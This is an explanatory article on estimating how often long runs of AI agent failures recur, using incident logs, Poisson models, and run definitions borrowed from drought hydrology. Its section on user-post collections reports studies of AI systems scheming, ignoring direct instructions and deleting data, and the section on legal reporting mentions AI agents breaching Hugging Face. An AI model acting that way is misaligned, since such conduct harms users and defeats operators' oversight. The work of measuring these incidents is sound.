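# Estimating how often long runs of AI failures recur, from incident logs

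## What a recurrence estimate says

A recurrence estimate is a statistical statement of how often events of a given severity are likely to happen again. Hydrologists make such estimates for floods, and reliability engineers for machine breakdowns. With a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system, the event may be a long run of failures, in which an agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) mishandles one task after another until somebody notices. Such a run can do more harm than the same number of failures spread over a year, because a support team that can correct a few errors a day cannot keep up with a thousand in an afternoon. To estimate how often to expect a run this bad, the system's operator or a regulator uses the incident log, which records what went wrong and when.

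A usable recurrence estimate gives an average rate, such as one run of 50 or more consecutive failures per 100 million tasks, with a stated margin of error, and applies for as long as the system and its use stay the same. Nearly every part of such an estimate depends on a choice made by the analyst.

### The terms, and an invented queue

Take an invented agent that works a single queue of 1,000,000 tasks a month and fails on 2% of them. That makes 20,000 failures a month, or one roughly every two minutes if the agent works around the clock. (The figures are made up; no real system lies behind them.)

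A *trial* is one opportunity to fail. In the queue it is a task; elsewhere it might be a request, a mile or a day. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that one prompt and one reply may be a sensible trial for a narrow service, but resolving a billing dispute can take several turns, so the assessor must decide where the task ends and how to count a customer who gives up halfway. A *failure* is a trial whose outcome meets a written definition of failure. Zhao distinguishes the failure from the verdict on it, because the person or program applying the definition can miss failures or reject acceptable work. If the operator replaces a lenient reviewer with a strict one, the logged failure rate goes up even though the agent hasn't changed.

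A *run* is a series of failures in which any gaps are shorter than a stated limit, so a lucky success during an outage need not split the run in two. A *severe run* is a run whose length or total harm reaches a stated level. *Exposure* is the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. The *recurrence rate* is the expected number of severe runs per unit of exposure or time. The *return period* is the reciprocal of that rate and is meaningful only while conditions stay the same. A rate of 0.01 severe runs a month gives a return period of 100 months, or 100 million tasks at the invented queue's million tasks a month. If the workload doubled and nothing else changed, the return period would still be 100 million tasks, but that would take only 50 months.

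To get a failure rate, a count of failures must be divided by exposure, such as miles driven. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, show how much this matters with California's records of self-driving test cars. The events counted are disengagements (exits from autonomous mode), not crashes. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements, nearly four times Zoox's 58. But Zoox had 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles, about seven times Waymo's 0.083.

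Even a correct failure rate leaves the operator's question open. Here are two sequences of 20 tasks, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success:

```
A:  0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0
B:  0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

A and B each contain six failures, a rate of 30%, but the six are consecutive in B and no two are consecutive in A. If the operator calls three failures in a row severe, A has no severe run and B has one. Similarly, a dashboard would show a 2% failure rate for the queue whether its 20,000 monthly failures came mostly one at a time or in 20 outages of 1,000 tasks each, and either could be the case.

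A more elaborate statistical model does not necessarily help. Reliability models that treat outcomes as independent use only the totals of successes and failures, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. Shuffling the log would not change the result. An analyst studying runs therefore has to keep the trials in order and specify how one trial relates to the next.

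### Independence and stationarity

The simplest model is a series of *Bernoulli trials*, in which each trial fails with the same probability *p*, here 0.02, whatever happened before. This is like tossing a heavily biased coin a million times a month.

That description assumes both independence and stationarity, and either can fail without the other. *Independence* means that the outcomes of other trials carry no information about the chance of failure on this one. *Stationarity* means that the statistical behaviour of the sequence does not change over time. Suppose the agent's failure probability is 1% until June and 3% afterwards, and the outcome of one task does not affect another. Given the month, the trials are independent, but the sequence is not stationary. Suppose instead that the agent keeps notes from task to task, and that a wrong note spoils the next dozen tasks until the agent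 overwrites it. If wrong notes occur at the same average frequency all year, the sequence is stationary, but the trials are not independent. The two cases can be hard to distinguish in a short log because either can produce a period with many failures.

According to Zhao, the Bernoulli model is justified for a piece of software if tasks arrive as independent draws from a stable pattern of use, the configuration is fixed, the software is reset between tasks, and outcomes are judged accurately. A working agent rarely meets all of these conditions. Its requests share users, caches and retrieved documents, and its operator may change the model, instructions or tools at any time. Zhao calls independence "an assumption to justify", and some evidence supports this caution. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that code edits by the GPT-4 version of SWE-agent, a programming agent,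 eventually succeed 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit, though harder edits may account for part of that gap.

The Bernoulli model describes numbered trials. For rare events spread over a long stretch of use, the usual model is the *Poisson process*. Events arrive at a constant average rate λ, and the number in one stretch carries no information about the number in any other stretch. The count over a stretch of length *t* then has mean λ*t*, its variance equals its mean, and the chance of no event at all is

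$$P(\text{none in } t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The formula follows from the coin. Let a severe run begin at any given task with probability one in 100 million. The chance that none begins in 100 million tasks is $(1 - 10^{-8})^{10^8}$, which is $e^{-1}$ to within any accuracy an operator could want. (Strictly, one run cannot begin inside another, so the starts are not quite independent. When severe runs are this rare the correction is negligible.)

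Outages can arrive as a Poisson process even if the failures within each outage depend strongly on one another, provided that the outages are far apart and have unrelated causes. Evidence that single failures cluster therefore does not rule out a Poisson model for severe runs, but it does mean that the rate of severe runs cannot be calculated from the 2% failure rate alone.

Real counts often vary more than a Poisson model with the same mean allows, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. Pan and colleagues modeled monthly disengagements, allowing for mileage and a steady trend, and compared the remaining variation with what a Poisson model predicts. The ratio of remaining to predicted variation was near 1 for Cruise and Zoox, about 2 for Waymo and about 3 for Pony AI. Changes in the fleet, different routes or a few bad months in a row could each raise the ratio, and an analyst can't tell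 which did from the ratio alone. An analyst who ignored the overdispersion would state Waymo's and Pony AI's figures with too much confidence.

### Reading a return period

Suppose that severe runs in the invented queue follow a Poisson process with a return period of 100 months. The gaps between runs then average 100 months but vary widely. A quiet period doesn't make the next run more likely, so after 90 quiet months the expected wait is still 100 months.

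With λ = 0.01 a month, the chance of at least one severe run in 100 months is

$$1 - e^{-0.01 \times 100} = 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63.$$

So there is a 37% chance that 100 months pass with no severe run, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. Half of all gaps between severe runs are shorter than 69 months (100 times the natural logarithm of 2), and the chance of a severe run within the first year is 11%.

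A severe run does not become more likely after a quiet spell, because under a Poisson process the chance of a run does not depend on when earlier runs occurred. After 90 quiet months, the chance for the coming month is still about 1%, as it was at the start. An operator who has just had a severe run still faces an 11% chance of another within a year. In practice, the operator has only an estimate of λ, so a long quiet spell is, if anything, mild evidence that the true rate is lower than the estimate.

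Hydrologists have struggled with this misreading for decades. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. In *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) calculates that a house in the zone such a flood would reach has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. The gaps between floods also vary widely. Over 98 years on the Embarras River in Illinois, the intervals between "10-year" floods ranged from 4 to 28 years. Because the term confuses people, USGS now encourages hydrologists to give annual probabilities instead. An operator could likewise report "about a 1% chance each month", which readers are less likely to mistake for a schedule.

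Stating the estimate as a monthly chance also fits the assumption that conditions stay the same. USGS warns that paving, new reservoirs and shifts in climate can change the size of a 100-year flood. An agent's circumstances change much faster than a river basin's, and few operators will run the same version for 100 months, or more than eight years. A 100-month return period is therefore best read as a small monthly chance under present conditions, not a forecast of the next eight years.

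An estimated recurrence interval can be longer than the period a log covers, because exposure adds up across similar machines. Zhao recounts a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused trouble on average once in roughly 5,000 years. If machines are alike, an analyst can pool them, and 5,000 machines running for one year supply as much use as one machine running for 5,000. By the same arithmetic, an operator with 100 queues like the invented one should expect a severe run somewhere about once a month on average. If all the queues share a model and a bad update breaks it, many of those runs may start on the same afternoon.

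### How far anyone has done this for AI

Research on this question has not got very far. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety and finds that existing work mostly generalises across incidents or traces their causes. Forecasting incidents is established practice in aviation, epidemiology, cybersecurity and shipping, and the paper lists as an open problem which of those methods would carry over to AI. It also leaves open whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. This matters a great deal for studying runs, because a database that records an outage of 1,000 failed tasks as a single incident contains no run lengths to measure.

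The closest existing methods use evaluation data rather than incident logs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to evaluation queries. It extrapolates from them to the riskiest queries expected in a much larger deployment, those that are one in a million or rarer. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that evaluation scores better forecast the worst deployment failures. It also notes that any such forecast can fail if deployment includes a rare kind of input missing from the evaluation set, which is a good reason to make estimates from incident logs as well. However, both papers deal with the severity or likelihood of bad outcomes on individual inputs, while a run depends on the order of outcomes across many trials.

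Reliability researchers have paid more attention to the order of outcomes, though to answer other questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats outcomes as independent and sketches how later models might drop that assumption. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues dropped it by fitting a model in which a hidden state of the conversation raises or lowers the chance of success. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 benchmark tasks in long continuous conversations and estimated the probability of a given number of successes in a row. Because they chose the order of the tasks, the sequences do not represent natural use. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent's progress as a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state, and computes the chance that the agent eventually completes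 its task.

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate a recurrence rate for long runs of AI failures from a deployment log, probably mainly for lack of data. Pan and colleagues decline to compute any rate from public incident narratives, which don't record exposure, such as hours of work or calls to tools. They also find no public field log that follows AI agents over time and records both failures and exposure. Voluntary reporting has the same limit in older fields. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that, according to NASA, its voluntary aviation safety reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency. Companies that run agents have much better records than the public does, and some may have made such estimates without publishing them. Statistical models for repeated events already exist, and Pan and colleagues expect them to work for agents once operators define the failure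 in advance and log it together with exposure.

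## Choosing an incident record

Five kinds of record are commonly used for AI failures. Only a complete operating log normally shows the order of the trials and which of them succeeded, so only that log can be used to estimate how often long runs of failures recur. Internal production tickets and vehicle reports that include mileage can be used to estimate the rate of separate episodes, such as outages per month. Collections of user posts and databases built from news support neither estimate, but they are the easiest records for an outsider to get.

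| Record | Unit | What gets in | Order of events | Denominator | Who decides | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete operating log | One task | Every task attempted | Exact | Tasks in the log | The operator | Run estimate |
| California vehicle reports | One disengagement | Events that meet the state's definition | By date | Miles per month | The company, under state rules | Rate of episodes |
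| Production tickets | One incident, however many failures it contains | Whatever trips an alarm or prompts a complaint | Start time of each incident | Not in the ticket | Engineers, staff and customers | Rate of episodes |
| News databases | One reported incident | Harm or near harm that reached the press | Unreliable | None | Journalists, then editors or software | Neither |
| User posts | One incident, after merging duplicates | Posts with convincing evidence | By date of post | None | Users, then a language model | Neither |

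### Complete operating logs

A complete operating log has one row for every task the agent attempted, with the time, the outcome and preferably the version of the agent that handled it. The invented queue would produce a million rows a month. Because the log includes successful tasks, the number of rows is the denominator of the failure rate, though the operator still decides what counts as a failure.

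An operator short of storage can discard the successes if the software numbers tasks as they arrive and records the number of each failure. An analyst can then tell that tasks 40,118 to 40,167 all failed, a run of 50, and that the next failure was task 40,203. Failure times alone are not enough, because the queue handles about 23 tasks a minute, and two failures logged in the same minute may be consecutive or may have 20 successes between them.

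Spot checks do not help much with runs either. If reviewers grade a random tenth of the tasks, their results give a good estimate of the 2% failure rate. But in a run of 50 failures, they would grade only about five tasks, and the analyst would have to guess whether the other 45 failed.

Outsiders rarely see a log of this kind, so most published work relies on the other four records.

### Vehicle reports with mileage

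California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements and the miles driven. Pan and colleagues calculated their rates from these figures. Companies record a disengagement when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take over, so they have to judge whether a driver who grabbed the wheel needed to.

The reports date each disengagement but give mileage by the month. An analyst can calculate a rate per thousand miles and see whether bad months cluster, but cannot tell whether two disengagements on the same day were one mile apart or a hundred. A disengagement also puts a human in charge of the car, which makes one failure less likely to lead straight into the next. An unattended agent has no human to take over, so even a perfect record of disengagements would be a poor guide to its runs of failures.

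Crash reports are a separate source. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence about AI harms into four tiers and puts vehicle crash filings in the top one, direct measurement. That ranking makes sense for counting crashes, but calculating a rate also requires mileage. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's standing order on crashes, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report each qualifying crash but not the miles their vehicles covered. The analyst has to find the mileage elsewhere and check that it covers the same vehicles and months.

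Reporting rules also change. California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed new reporting requirements in April 2025, so anyone pooling several years of filings should check which definition applied in each year. Even so, mandatory vehicle reports are still the best public example of failures recorded alongside exposure, and researchers can use them to test how many failures are missing from news coverage.

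### Production tickets

When a cloud service breaks, an alarm or a person opens a ticket, which engineers use to track the problem until they fix it. Two Microsoft studies show what these tickets contain for generative AI, which produces text or images.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected hundreds of thousands of tickets from June 2020 to February 2024. They used tickets that engineers had resolved or mitigated, and identified the relevant ones by service name or by words such as "GPT" in the title. For closer study, they kept only high-severity incidents with a detailed account of the cause, and dropped false alarms. Company policy prevented them from publishing counts, so the paper shows what share of incidents had a given cause but not how often incidents happened.

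Humans reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from older kinds of service, and note that users are often the ones who spot bad answers. Software can count the error codes that a broken server returns, but a wrong answer can look like any other. A run of wrong answers may therefore continue until a customer complains, so the ticket may be opened long after the run began.

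A single entry can leave out a lot about the failures it covers. For example, one ticket in the study had an alarm that went off whenever more than 4% of calls failed over the past 60 minutes. The ticket lists counts for five types of error, totaling 82 failures, but not the order of those failures or the successes between them.

Suppose the operator of the invented queue installed the same alarm. The queue handles about 1,389 tasks an hour in a 30-day month and normally fails about 28 of them, and the alarm goes off at 56 failures. With the usual scattered failures, a run of 50 would bring the hour's total to about 77 and set off the alarm. A run of 20 would bring it to about 47, which is too few. But 70 failures spread through the hour, no two in succession, would also set it off. Tickets from this alarm would therefore record hours with many failures, and some of those hours would contain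 long runs.

The other study has a smaller sample but gives its actual size. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs language models for customers. Automatic monitors caught 115 of the 156 incidents, and 150 of the 156 affected a single endpoint (the address through which customers reach a particular model). In 75 cases engineers only watched, often because the problem resolved on its own.

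These figures support a rate of 12 separate episodes a week (156 in 13 weeks). They do not give a rate per request, because the study publishes no total number of requests. They also provide little information about the worst cases. Microsoft grades incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4, and the study sampled only grades 2 and 2.5 (the latter for incidents as serious as grade 2 but resolved in business hours). There may have been no grade 0 or 1 incidents in those three months, but a sample that excludes those grades by design is unsuitable for estimating how bad an outage can get.

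Duration is a poor substitute for run length. In April 2025, a quarter of the incidents lasted longer than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation. The invented queue would handle about 44,000 tasks in 32 hours, and the ticket alone would not show whether 500 or 40,000 of them failed.

An engineer inside the company can avoid much of this problem. Ranganathan and colleagues had runtime logs as well as tickets, and could calculate, for instance, that one customer's timeout errors fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. An analyst with that access can use the ticket to find the right stretch of log and measure the run there. This works only for runs that led to a ticket, so the full log is still the better place to start.

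### Databases built from news

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, which gathers cases where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Human editors check whether AI was involved enough for each submission to qualify. Stanford HAI considers these records higher in quality than automated ones, but says they appear more slowly and are skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

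The AI Incident Database adds some incidents years after they happened, so its entries are not in chronological order. In September 2026 it listed the case of a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in 2022 for tracking his estranged wife with a licence-plate reader. The next entry was an October 2024 knife attack in Zurich, which the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. Such late additions change the totals for past years. The newest entry that month was number 1697, but this number is an identifier, not a count of incidents.

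The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them, according to MIT's *Incident timeline*. An analyst who finds the same trend in both therefore has only one source for it. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes an export of the tracker dated 10 June 2026, which has 1,498 incidents with one row for each.

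The tracker's added columns are useful for sorting. Each row has severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, and fields for the year and the number of people affected. Of the 1,498 incidents, 567 fall under malicious actors and 314 under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. An analyst interested in system failures would therefore exclude most of the database, and the remaining 314 incidents still don't come from a sequence of trials.

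The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor, because software collects its incidents from news in many languages. Its monthly total reached 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists harm to property, communities or the environment among the qualifying harms. The OECD defines an incident as covering "an event, circumstance, or series of events", so a single entry can correctly represent a whole run of failures.

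A single entry can also stand for hundreds of unrelated events. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is one entry in the monitor, and it is based on a report of more than 300 separate incidents in July. Conversely, one event covered by several newspapers may have several entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, three individual cases were left.

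The same search of the AI Incident Database produced 12 matches for 2025, compared with two for 2024. A language model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from two entries about chatbots in general, including one on OpenAI's statement about how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The calculated increase in harm from 2024 is either sixfold or a factor of thousands, depending on how the analyst treats those two entries.

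None of these databases has a denominator. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. For the chatbot question, they had to estimate exposure themselves from company statements, surveys and web traffic. They estimated that harmful conversations grew about 1.7-fold between 2024 and 2025 while relevant conversations grew about threefold, so the risk per conversation fell even as the number of incidents rose.

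Public databases are still useful. Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded total as a lower bound on harm, since the true amount can't be less than what has been reported, assuming the reports are accurate. The incident descriptions can also suggest what kinds of severe run to look for in a private log.

### Collections of user posts

The Loss of Control Observatory collects incidents that AI users describe in posts on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the Observatory's total for 2026 is more than 1,600 incidents. The OECD entry records over 300 in July, nearly double the number in June.

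The method behind these figures comes from Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users or developers do not share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They found 3,391,950 posts with screenshots or links to conversations between October 2025 and March 2026. They used a cheap language model to cut these to 183,420 and a stronger one to score the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming. Keeping the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merging duplicates left them with 698 incidents.

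The scoring seems reasonably consistent. On 52 test posts, agreement was 0.77 between the stronger model and the human consensus, where 1 is perfect, and 0.70 between two human reviewers. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left only 182. Some posts may also be fake or exaggerated, even though the model was instructed to reject doubtful ones.

The way the method removes duplicates is a more serious problem for anyone studying runs. It merges posts about the same product and the same type of action, such as Claude deleting data, if they appear within 60 days of each other and are worded similarly enough. This sensibly stops one viral story from counting many times, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that it can also combine two real accidents that happened weeks apart. The method is most likely to merge separate incidents into one when similar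 failures occur in a run.

A failure enters the record only if somebody notices it, thinks it worth mentioning and posts it with evidence, so an AI customer-service agent could mishandle a thousand refunds without anyone posting about it. According to Eastern Eye, most of the people who posted failures in 2026 were software developers using AI at work, and the observatory believes its figures are too low.

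Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. This is fair evidence that more talk about scheming does not explain the whole increase. It does not show that the systems became more likely to misbehave, because the number of posts measures how much people talked about AI, not how much they used it.

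### What the law requires companies to record

Laws on AI mostly require reports of serious incidents, which are very different from an operating log. Mengesha and colleagues describe two main reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act. Article 73 requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days. The authorities have no mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public, and the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

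The Act also has logging rules, which are more useful for studying runs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Neither article requires an entry for every success. Even a full six-month log would cover only six million tasks in the invented queue. If severe runs have a return period of 100 million tasks, the chance of finding at least one in that log is about 6%.

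The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect in 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. The EU has since postponed its main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. The California and New York laws apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues describe the reportable events as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires the reports to be public.

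These thresholds can be high. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, so an analyst working from official reports would find the incident in the EU's files but perhaps not in California's. A thousand botched support tasks would be very unlikely to meet a threshold that this breach did not.

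GovAI, a research organisation, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that regulators specify what data the leading developers must preserve. The rule on preserving data would probably help more with estimating how often runs recur. Broader reporting would produce more reports of separate episodes, but an analyst would still need the sequence of successes and failures around each one.

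## Turning a log into runs of failures

Two analysts can find different runs in the same log, because each has to decide what counts as a failure and what ends a run. Hydrologists had the same problem with droughts. Yevjevich (1967), in *An Objective Approach to Definitions and Investigations of Continental Hydrologic Droughts*, found estimates of the return period of the 1930s drought on the Upper Missouri River that ranged from 75 to 3,000 years. He partly blamed the lack of an "objective definition" of drought, meaning one that leads different people to identify the same droughts from the same data. Such a definition still involves choices, but it makes them explicit.

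Turning an incident log into runs of failures requires a failure definition, a severity scale, a clock, a method for cleaning the records and a rule for ending a run. The analyst should settle these in that order and write them down before extracting any runs, because it is otherwise too easy to pick a rule that hides a known run.

### Failure, severity and the clock

Pan and colleagues recommend defining failure to include unacceptable conduct, such as a privacy breach, as well as wrong results. They would count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the task to a person. That is sensible for a single task but less so for many in a row, because an agent that hands over 500 consecutive tasks can overwhelm the people who receive them. An operator worried about workload should log handovers as a separate outcome and decide in advance whether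 a handover ends a run of failures.

Each failure also needs a severity. Grades like Microsoft's 0 to 4 are fine for deciding whom to alert, but an analyst can't add them, since nobody knows how many grade-3 incidents equal one at grade 1. Totalling the harm in a run requires a unit that can be added, such as money or the minutes of staff time needed to fix each failure. Some harms, such as injuries, need a separate column. Whoever assigns the severities should rate each failure without seeing the ones around it, or failures from a notorious outage may get higher severities than identical ones from a quiet day.

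The clock can count trials, another measure of exposure such as hours of operation, or calendar time. In the invented queue, 50 consecutive failures take about two minutes at the average pace, but more than 20 minutes at night if traffic falls to a tenth. Counting trials is better when harm grows with each failed task, and calendar time is better when it depends on how quickly people react. It helps to extract the runs on one clock but record their size in both trials and calendar time.

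### Putting the records in order

Failures belong in the order they happened, not the order people reported them. *Assess and Summarize* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of Microsoft's cloud outages, reproduces the records of one email failure. Customers felt its effects from 14:20, but the five tickets have start times between 14:28 and 17:06 and come from five services. An analyst who had only the tickets might mistake this for five separate problems spread over more than two and a half hours. With customer complaints, sorting by report date can scatter a real run, for example when customers take two weeks to report 50 wrong refunds from one afternoon. It can also create a false run when a clerk enters a week's complaints on Monday morning.

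The next step is to remove duplicates. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database that described only 815 incidents, nearly five reports for each. Human editors link the reports to incidents, and the wording can mislead them. When a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, one headline reported that 54 workers were treated and another that 24 were sent to hospital. A program that compared the casualty figures might count two accidents.

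As with the Loss of Control Observatory's posts, merging too much is the greater danger for a study of runs. The AI Incident Database has a separate category, "variant", for a new event that resembles an earlier incident, and analysts should keep this distinction. In an operating log, the analyst should remove duplicates by task number, not by similar wording. If the software automatically retries a task and gives up after three attempts, the log may show three failures where the customer experienced one. A study of harm to customers should count that task once, by its final outcome.

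The analyst then marks each change of model version and each stretch when the agent or the log was down. A new version shouldn't end a run by itself, since a customer who gets 30 wrong answers from the old version and 20 from the new one has still had 50 wrong answers. The run's entry should name both versions. *A global evaluation of streamflow drought characteristics* (Fleig, Tallaksen and colleagues, 2006) filled gaps of up to 15 days in river records by interpolation. Missing task outcomes shouldn't be filled this way, because they don't change gradually as river flow usually does. If a run reaches the edge of a missing stretch, its recorded length is a minimum.

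### Length and accumulated harm

Yevjevich's theory of runs provides a way to measure what is left. The hydrologist picks a level of river flow, and a drought lasts for as long as the flow stays below it. The *run-length* is the drought's duration. The *run-sum* is the shortfall accumulated over that time, and dividing it by the duration gives the average shortfall. In an incident log, the failure definition takes the place of the chosen flow level, and the harm from each failure takes the place of the shortfall. If $h_t$ is the harm from trial *t*, and is zero for a success, then a run has

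$$L = \text{number of failures}, \qquad S = \sum_{t \in \text{run}} h_t .$$

*L* and *S* tend to rise together, but neither can replace the other. Yevjevich calculated a correlation of 0.80 between run-length and run-sum for a simple series of independent, normally distributed values, where any value below the mean counts as a deficit. The correlation would be weaker for independent failures whose severity varies more widely. Pan and colleagues think this kind of variation is common with agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic.

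The results should therefore list both numbers for each run, along with the run's start and end times. *Run Theory for Climate Extremes* (2026), a software tutorial that applies the method to droughts and wet spells in Bali, also records the peak of each event and the time between events. Both are easy to add. For an agent, the peak would be the worst single failure in the run.

### Strict and gap-tolerant runs

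Under a *strict* rule, any success ends the run. A *gap-tolerant* rule allows a stated number of successes, or a stated length of time, before the run ends.

Hydrologists adopted gap-tolerant rules because a brief shower can lift a river above the chosen level for a day in the middle of a dry summer. Fleig and colleagues call the droughts on either side of such a gap "mutually dependent" and recommend combining them. The simplest method joins two droughts if the gap between them lasts no more than a set number of days, and earlier studies had used five or six. A combined drought has two durations, one that includes the wet days between the original droughts and one that leaves them out.

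Strict runs can miss a serious fault entirely. Suppose a fault makes half of the invented queue's tasks fail, at random, for an hour. About 700 tasks fail, but the strict runs average only two failures each. If the operator allows gaps of up to 20 successes within a run, the hour almost certainly becomes a single run. However, when failures are scattered at the normal 2% rate, the same rule joins about a third of them to the next one. Allowing gaps of up to ten minutes would not work, because a task normally fails every two minutes or so, and ordinary scattered failures would be joined into runs averaging about 100 failures.

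Fleig and colleagues tested gaps from 0 to 30 days on several rivers. The average size of the worst drought in a year generally began to level off at about five days, and for most rivers it changed little beyond 10 to 15. For a Hawaiian stream that rises and falls quickly it kept growing, so there was no obvious place to stop. An analyst with an incident log should run the same test and report the results for several limits if they don't settle down. (There are also statistical ways to choose the gap, which belong with extreme-value methods.)

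### A log of 40 tasks

Here are 40 consecutive tasks from the invented queue, during an unusually bad two minutes. A zero means the task succeeded, and any other digit is the number of minutes of staff time needed to fix the failure.

```
Tasks  1-10:   0 0 1 2 1 0 1 1 0 0
Tasks 11-20:   0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0
Tasks 21-30:   0 0 0 3 2 0 2 2 0 0
Tasks 31-40:   0 0 0 0 9 0 0 0 0 0
```

The log contains 15 failures, which caused 29 minutes of lost time in total. We call a run severe by length if it contains at least four failures, and severe by harm if it caused at least eight minutes of lost time. These thresholds are very low because the log is very small.

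| Run rule | Runs, by task number | Severe by length | Severe by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success ends the run | 3–5, 7–8, 12–16, 24–25, 27–28, 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaps of one success allowed | 3–8, 12–16, 24–28, 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Gaps of up to three successes allowed | 3–16, 24–28, 35 | 2 | 3 |

Under the strict rule, each column has one severe run. The severe run by length is tasks 12 to 16, which lost five minutes in total, and the severe run by harm consists of task 35 alone.

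As the allowed gap grows, the number of runs that are severe by length rises from one to three, then falls to two. Allowing a gap of one success joins short runs into longer ones, two of which become severe. Allowing a gap of three joins two severe runs into a single run of ten failures spread over 14 tasks. An operator who wants a low count can therefore choose either the strictest rule or a very loose one, which is a good reason to require the rule in writing beforehand.

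The definition of failure matters just as much. If the operator counted anything fixable in a minute as a success, tasks 12 to 16 would all become successes and the longest strict run would disappear.

Adding up the minutes also assumes that nobody starts repairs until the run is over. If a support team works throughout, the harm may depend more on the size of its backlog. Fleig and colleagues describe a method for this, the *sequent peak algorithm*, which engineers developed for designing reservoirs. In terms of the queue, with *c* as the repair work the team can do in the time one task takes, the backlog after task *t* is

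$$B_t = \max(0,\; B_{t-1} + h_t - c).$$

If the queue has a generously staffed team, with *c* equal to one minute, no backlog forms during tasks 12 to 16. These tasks are the longest strict run in the log, but they do no harm for an operator whose main concern is an overwhelmed support team. Tasks 24 to 28 leave the team four minutes behind, and task 35 leaves it eight minutes behind.

### Several streams at once

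The invented queue is easy to put in order because it is a single line of tasks. Most services handle many users at once, often with several agents, and the order depends on whose tasks the analyst follows. Take three users who send requests in turn:

```
User:     A B C A B C A B C A B C
Outcome:  0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0
```

No two failures are consecutive across the whole service, but user B has had four in a row and may well have given up. An outage that spoiled one request from each of the three users would produce a run of three failures for the service but only one failure per user.

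The analyst should choose the stream according to the harm being studied. If the harm is that one customer is repeatedly refused a refund, the analyst should order failures by user. If it is a swamped support desk, the analyst should order them across the service. Ordering by agent helps find a faulty copy of the software, but when one agent fails 20 times in a row, the run itself may cause no harm if the failures affect 20 different customers who would each easily tolerate a single mistake.

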